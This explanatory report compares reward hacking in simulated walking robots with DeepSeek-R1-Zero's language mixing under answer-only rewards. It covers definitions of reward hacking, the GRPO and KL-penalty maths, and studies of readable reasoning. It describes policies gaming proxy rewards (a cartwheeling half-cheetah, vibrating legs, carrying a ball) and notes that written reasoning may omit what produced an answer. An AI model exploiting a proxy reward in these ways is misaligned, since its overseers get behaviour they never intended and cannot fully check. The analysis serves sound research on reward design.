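The theorem is about whether a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, not whether training will find it. By this standard, almost every reward for walking is hackable, including those that produce good gaits. A hack can also go undiscovered for a long time. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment with the simulated half-cheetah in which a policy learned to cartwheel and scored so far above earlier results that it broke the simulator. The ordinary running gaits had been local optima, and they seemed like the right solution only because training had not found anything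 that scored higher.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way closer to engineering practice. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

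For gaits, the base policy could be a humanoid that imitates recorded walking. If the designer preferred the imitator, a humanoid with flailing arms would count as reward hacking whether it moved faster than the imitator or at the same speed. This report calls the same-speed case underdetermination. The definition identifies a bad outcome in both cases but doesn't separate their causes, which need different remedies.

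### Sorting the gait faults

The table classifies some of the faults by the three causes defined earlier. These classifications are only as reliable as the comparisons of return that support them, most of which come from a few training runs.

| Fault | Evidence from the scores | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Limping on the left and not the right | Mirror-image gaits earn the same return | Underdetermined objective, by proof |
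| Arms overhead, 2017 humanoid | Some gaits differed between seeds without affecting the score | Underdetermined objective |
| Less humanlike walk, NAVIAI without reference motion | Speed reward of 2.48, against 2.45 for the humanlike walk | Underdetermined objective |
| Vibrating legs, A1 | Closer to the commanded speed than the calmer gaits at most speeds | Probably reward hacking |
| Carrying the ball to the target | More hits than throwing it | Probably reward hacking |
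| Standing still under a heavy effort penalty | About 1 point a step, against about 3.2 for walking | Local optimum |
| Backward hop in place of a backflip | Return of 0.730, against 0.791 for the flip | Local optimum |

The first row explains which leg limps, but not why a body limps at all. Yu and colleagues' running biped used less torque with an even gait than with a limp, so the limp probably received slightly less reward, which suggests that it was a local optimum.

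### A language model trained on answers alone

A similar problem has arisen in language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model can be treated as a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning without first imitating human-written solutions.

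The reward had two equally weighted parts. One scored whether the final answer was correct, and the other whether the reasoning and answer appeared inside the required markers. Neither scored the reasoning itself, which Guo and colleagues deliberately left unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

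The training algorithm, called GRPO, is a relative of PPO. It samples 16 answers to each question and uses the group's average in place of a value function. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, and the format scores are all equal. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, as the hip and shoulder did in the earlier example of a walking step.

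If half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones mix languages, the pushes cancel, and the likelihood of mixing doesn't change. If three of the four correct answers mix languages, but only six of the 12 wrong ones do, the pushes on mixed answers total 3 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, or about 1.7, so mixing becomes more likely. Whether language mixing is a free choice or a rewarded one therefore depends on whether it helps the model reach correct answers.

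### Example data for the successor

DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, first learned from examples. Guo and colleagues sampled R1-Zero's solutions to thousands of problems and kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a conversational style, and another language model used them as a guide to rewrite the rest, translating the reasoning into the language of the question where necessary. People then checked the results. Reinforcement learning resumed after the model had trained on this data, now with a reward for the share of words in the intended language.

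The first checkpoint trained on the examples, Dev1, followed instructions better than R1-Zero, scoring 71.7 against 46.6 on IF-Eval, but its AIME score was only 59.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute that drop to the small size of the example set. After further training, the final R1 scored 83.3 on IF-Eval and 79.8% on AIME. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad it scored 78.8%, still below R1-Zero's 88.1%. Too much changed between the two models to say how much of that gap comes from making the output readable.

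In a separate test, Guo and colleagues used a smaller model that had trained on the same example data. Without the language reward, its reasoning still drifted further from the intended language as reinforcement learning continued. With the reward, its language stayed consistent, and it scored about the same in mathematics and slightly worse at coding.

In gait terms, the examples set the starting point, and the language reward was like a hand-written style term applied throughout training. AMP's discriminator instead brings the examples into the reward at every step.

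### The drift penalty as a prior over text

Language-model training often includes another safeguard, a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning began. The objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is a complete text, $r(x)$ its reward, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ the reference model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ averages the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes its own texts than the reference does. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

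Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reference model is a prior, in the sense of a starting estimate of which texts are likely, and the reward is evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the best model would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training on reward alone made the text less fluent and less varied.

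When two kinds of output earn the same reward, the prior determines their relative frequency. Suppose the reference model writes clear solutions nine times as often as mixed-language ones, and both earn the same reward. The exponential factor is then the same for both, so the best model keeps the nine-to-one ratio. If mixed-language solutions earn 0.01 more on average, the result depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, their frequency relative to clear solutions grows by a factor of only 1.1. At $\beta = 0.001$, it grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and clear solutions almost disappear.

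For R1-Zero the weight was 0.001. The factor of 22,000 shows how weakly a penalty of this size counteracts even a small advantage in reward. It is not a prediction, because GRPO rescales the rewards and real training stops far short of the theoretical optimum.

AMP's style reward also depends on how often the policy produces a movement compared with the reference. With an ideal discriminator, a movement that the policy makes nine times too often loses 0.56 points of style reward, or 0.28 points of the total. A text that is nine times too frequent loses $0.001 \times \ln 9$, about 0.002 points, when a correct answer is worth 1. By this rough measure, AMP's prior is over a hundred times stronger than the penalty on text.

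Guo and colleagues also replaced R1-Zero's reference with the current model every 400 steps, to give training more room to explore. Over 10,400 steps, this amounts to 26 successive references. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model could drift, but not how far it could end up from the original. An accidental habit that didn't affect the score could become part of the next reference, and the penalty would then preserve it.

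The KL penalty in the 2017 humanoid's training is an extreme case of this because it compares each policy with the one that collected the latest batch of data. The penalty keeps the updates stable but adds no information about how people move. A reference can act as a prior only if it stays close to something the designer approves of.

### Does readable reasoning survive?

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) counted language switches outside formulas in answers to 500 mathematics problems posed in Chinese. They compared models at different stages of training, including the QwQ reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team.

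| Model | Training | Answers with a switch | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction only | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Plus examples and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ32B-Preview | Plus rewards for correct answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ32B | Later version | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers, no examples | 10.9% | 0.82% |
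| DeepSeek-R1 | Examples, then rewards, including one for language | 27.1% | 0.38% |

In Qwen, human examples and preferences reduced mixing, but rewards for correct answers raised it sharply. Li and colleagues followed a separate model through training and found that mixing became more common with more reinforcement learning, and that mixed answers scored better than others in the same group.

The DeepSeek rows don't fit the company's own account, since R1-Zero switched languages in fewer answers than R1. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most probable next token, a method that Guo and colleagues had found causes repetition and unstable results in models with long outputs. As with gaits, the ranking of the two models also depends on the measure, since R1-Zero switched less often but wrote a larger share of its text in the other language.

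To test whether mixing languages helps, Li and colleagues restricted QwQ32B-Preview to Chinese on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but it rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. The restriction is like holding a trained runner's arms at its sides, since the model learned to reason with both languages available and may depend on them. Training with the restriction is a better test, and when Guo and colleagues did that, the mathematics scores hardly changed.

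*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that denser switching had no significant effect on accuracy. Together, these results suggest that language mixing mostly makes no difference in mathematics, apart from a small advantage for some tasks and models, so it is closer to flailing arms than to vibrating legs.

Language mixing is also only one part of readability. Many of the switches that Li and colleagues describe are single technical terms, such as "undefined", which a bilingual reader would hardly notice. But R1's reasoning could still be hard to follow after training with the example data and the language reward. When Guo and colleagues sampled it to build a larger training set, they filtered out mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code because the output was "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read". Neither group measured whether people could follow the reasoning from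 start to finish. The evidence therefore supports only the conclusion that consistent language can survive heavy reinforcement learning if training keeps rewarding it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Anyone can spot a bad gait in a few seconds of video. Written reasoning is harder to check. The mathematics solutions in R1's training data average about 6,000 tokens, and only someone who knows the subject can tell a strange but valid step from a mistake. A gait is also the whole behaviour, whereas written reasoning may leave out some of what produced the answer. Guo and colleagues caution that R1's lively first-person style mainly reflects their own design choices and may lead users to trust R1 more than they should.

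Good examples of walking are also easy to collect. The A1's motion prior needed only 4.5 seconds of motion data from a dog. R1's example data needed annotators, filtering and a second round of checks, and it came from the model whose style the engineers wanted to correct.

Finally, simulated bodies walk no better than the people who judge them, but R1-Zero scored above the average human competitor on AIME. People cannot record examples of reasoning better than their own. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors". If so, rewriting it in a human style could remove something useful, and a judge who could not solve the problem might not notice.

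### Natural is not always what the designer wants

The same objection applies to robots. Ayyıldız and Polat cautioned that a robot's best gait may not be a human one. A motion prior made from human recordings would penalize the same-side arm swing that made their humanoid slightly faster than the human pattern did. Those recordings could be the wrong standard for a designer who only wants a robot to cross a warehouse using little energy.

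Hardware limits give one reason to prefer natural gaits. Escontrela and colleagues did not run the A1's vibrating gait on the real robot because it was too violent. People and animals also move under limits on force and energy, so copying them steers a policy away from many movements that would break a machine. This is a reason to avoid violent shaking, but not unnatural postures that a robot could hold without damage, such as keeping its arms overhead. Hand-written penalties also stopped the vibration, and the hardware limits do not show that a dog's gait is the best one for the A1.

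The other reply is that people often want natural movement for its own sake. DeepMimic and AMP came from computer animation, where the goal is a lifelike character. People who share a building with a robot may also find a familiar walk easier to predict, although Escontrela and colleagues did not test how people respond to their robot. In both cases, natural movement is part of what the designer wants, but the task reward leaves it out.

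### What the examples add and leave out

A motion prior supplies information about the designer's intent that the task reward lacks. At the A1 policy's rate of 30 decisions a second, 4.5 seconds of dog motion is about 135 poses. Those poses show which legs move together, how high the feet rise and how far the trunk tilts, so the designer doesn't have to list these traits or set a weight for each.

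Example clips only provide information about the motions they contain. When all the clips showed walking, AMP's humanoids never ran, because the prior discouraged any motion that the clips didn't include. Where the examples don't distinguish two behaviours, the optimizer again determines which one the robot learns. Symmetry rules also leave some behaviour undetermined, since the mirror loss still allowed the G1 to hop on both feet.

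Examples also carry traits that nobody chose. A motion clip can include a limp or, after retargeting, a sliding foot. R1-Zero's prior was a model trained mostly on Chinese and English text, and Guo and colleagues suspect that this is why R1-Zero mixed the two languages. They also found that some web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the prior may have accidentally picked up their style.

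The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also applies when a prior is added, because the combined reward for task and style is still a proxy. They suggest treating learned rewards as aids to training rather than as specifications to optimize. AMP's discriminator can learn to reject a fault that it first scored well, but only if the fault appears in its inputs and not in the recordings.
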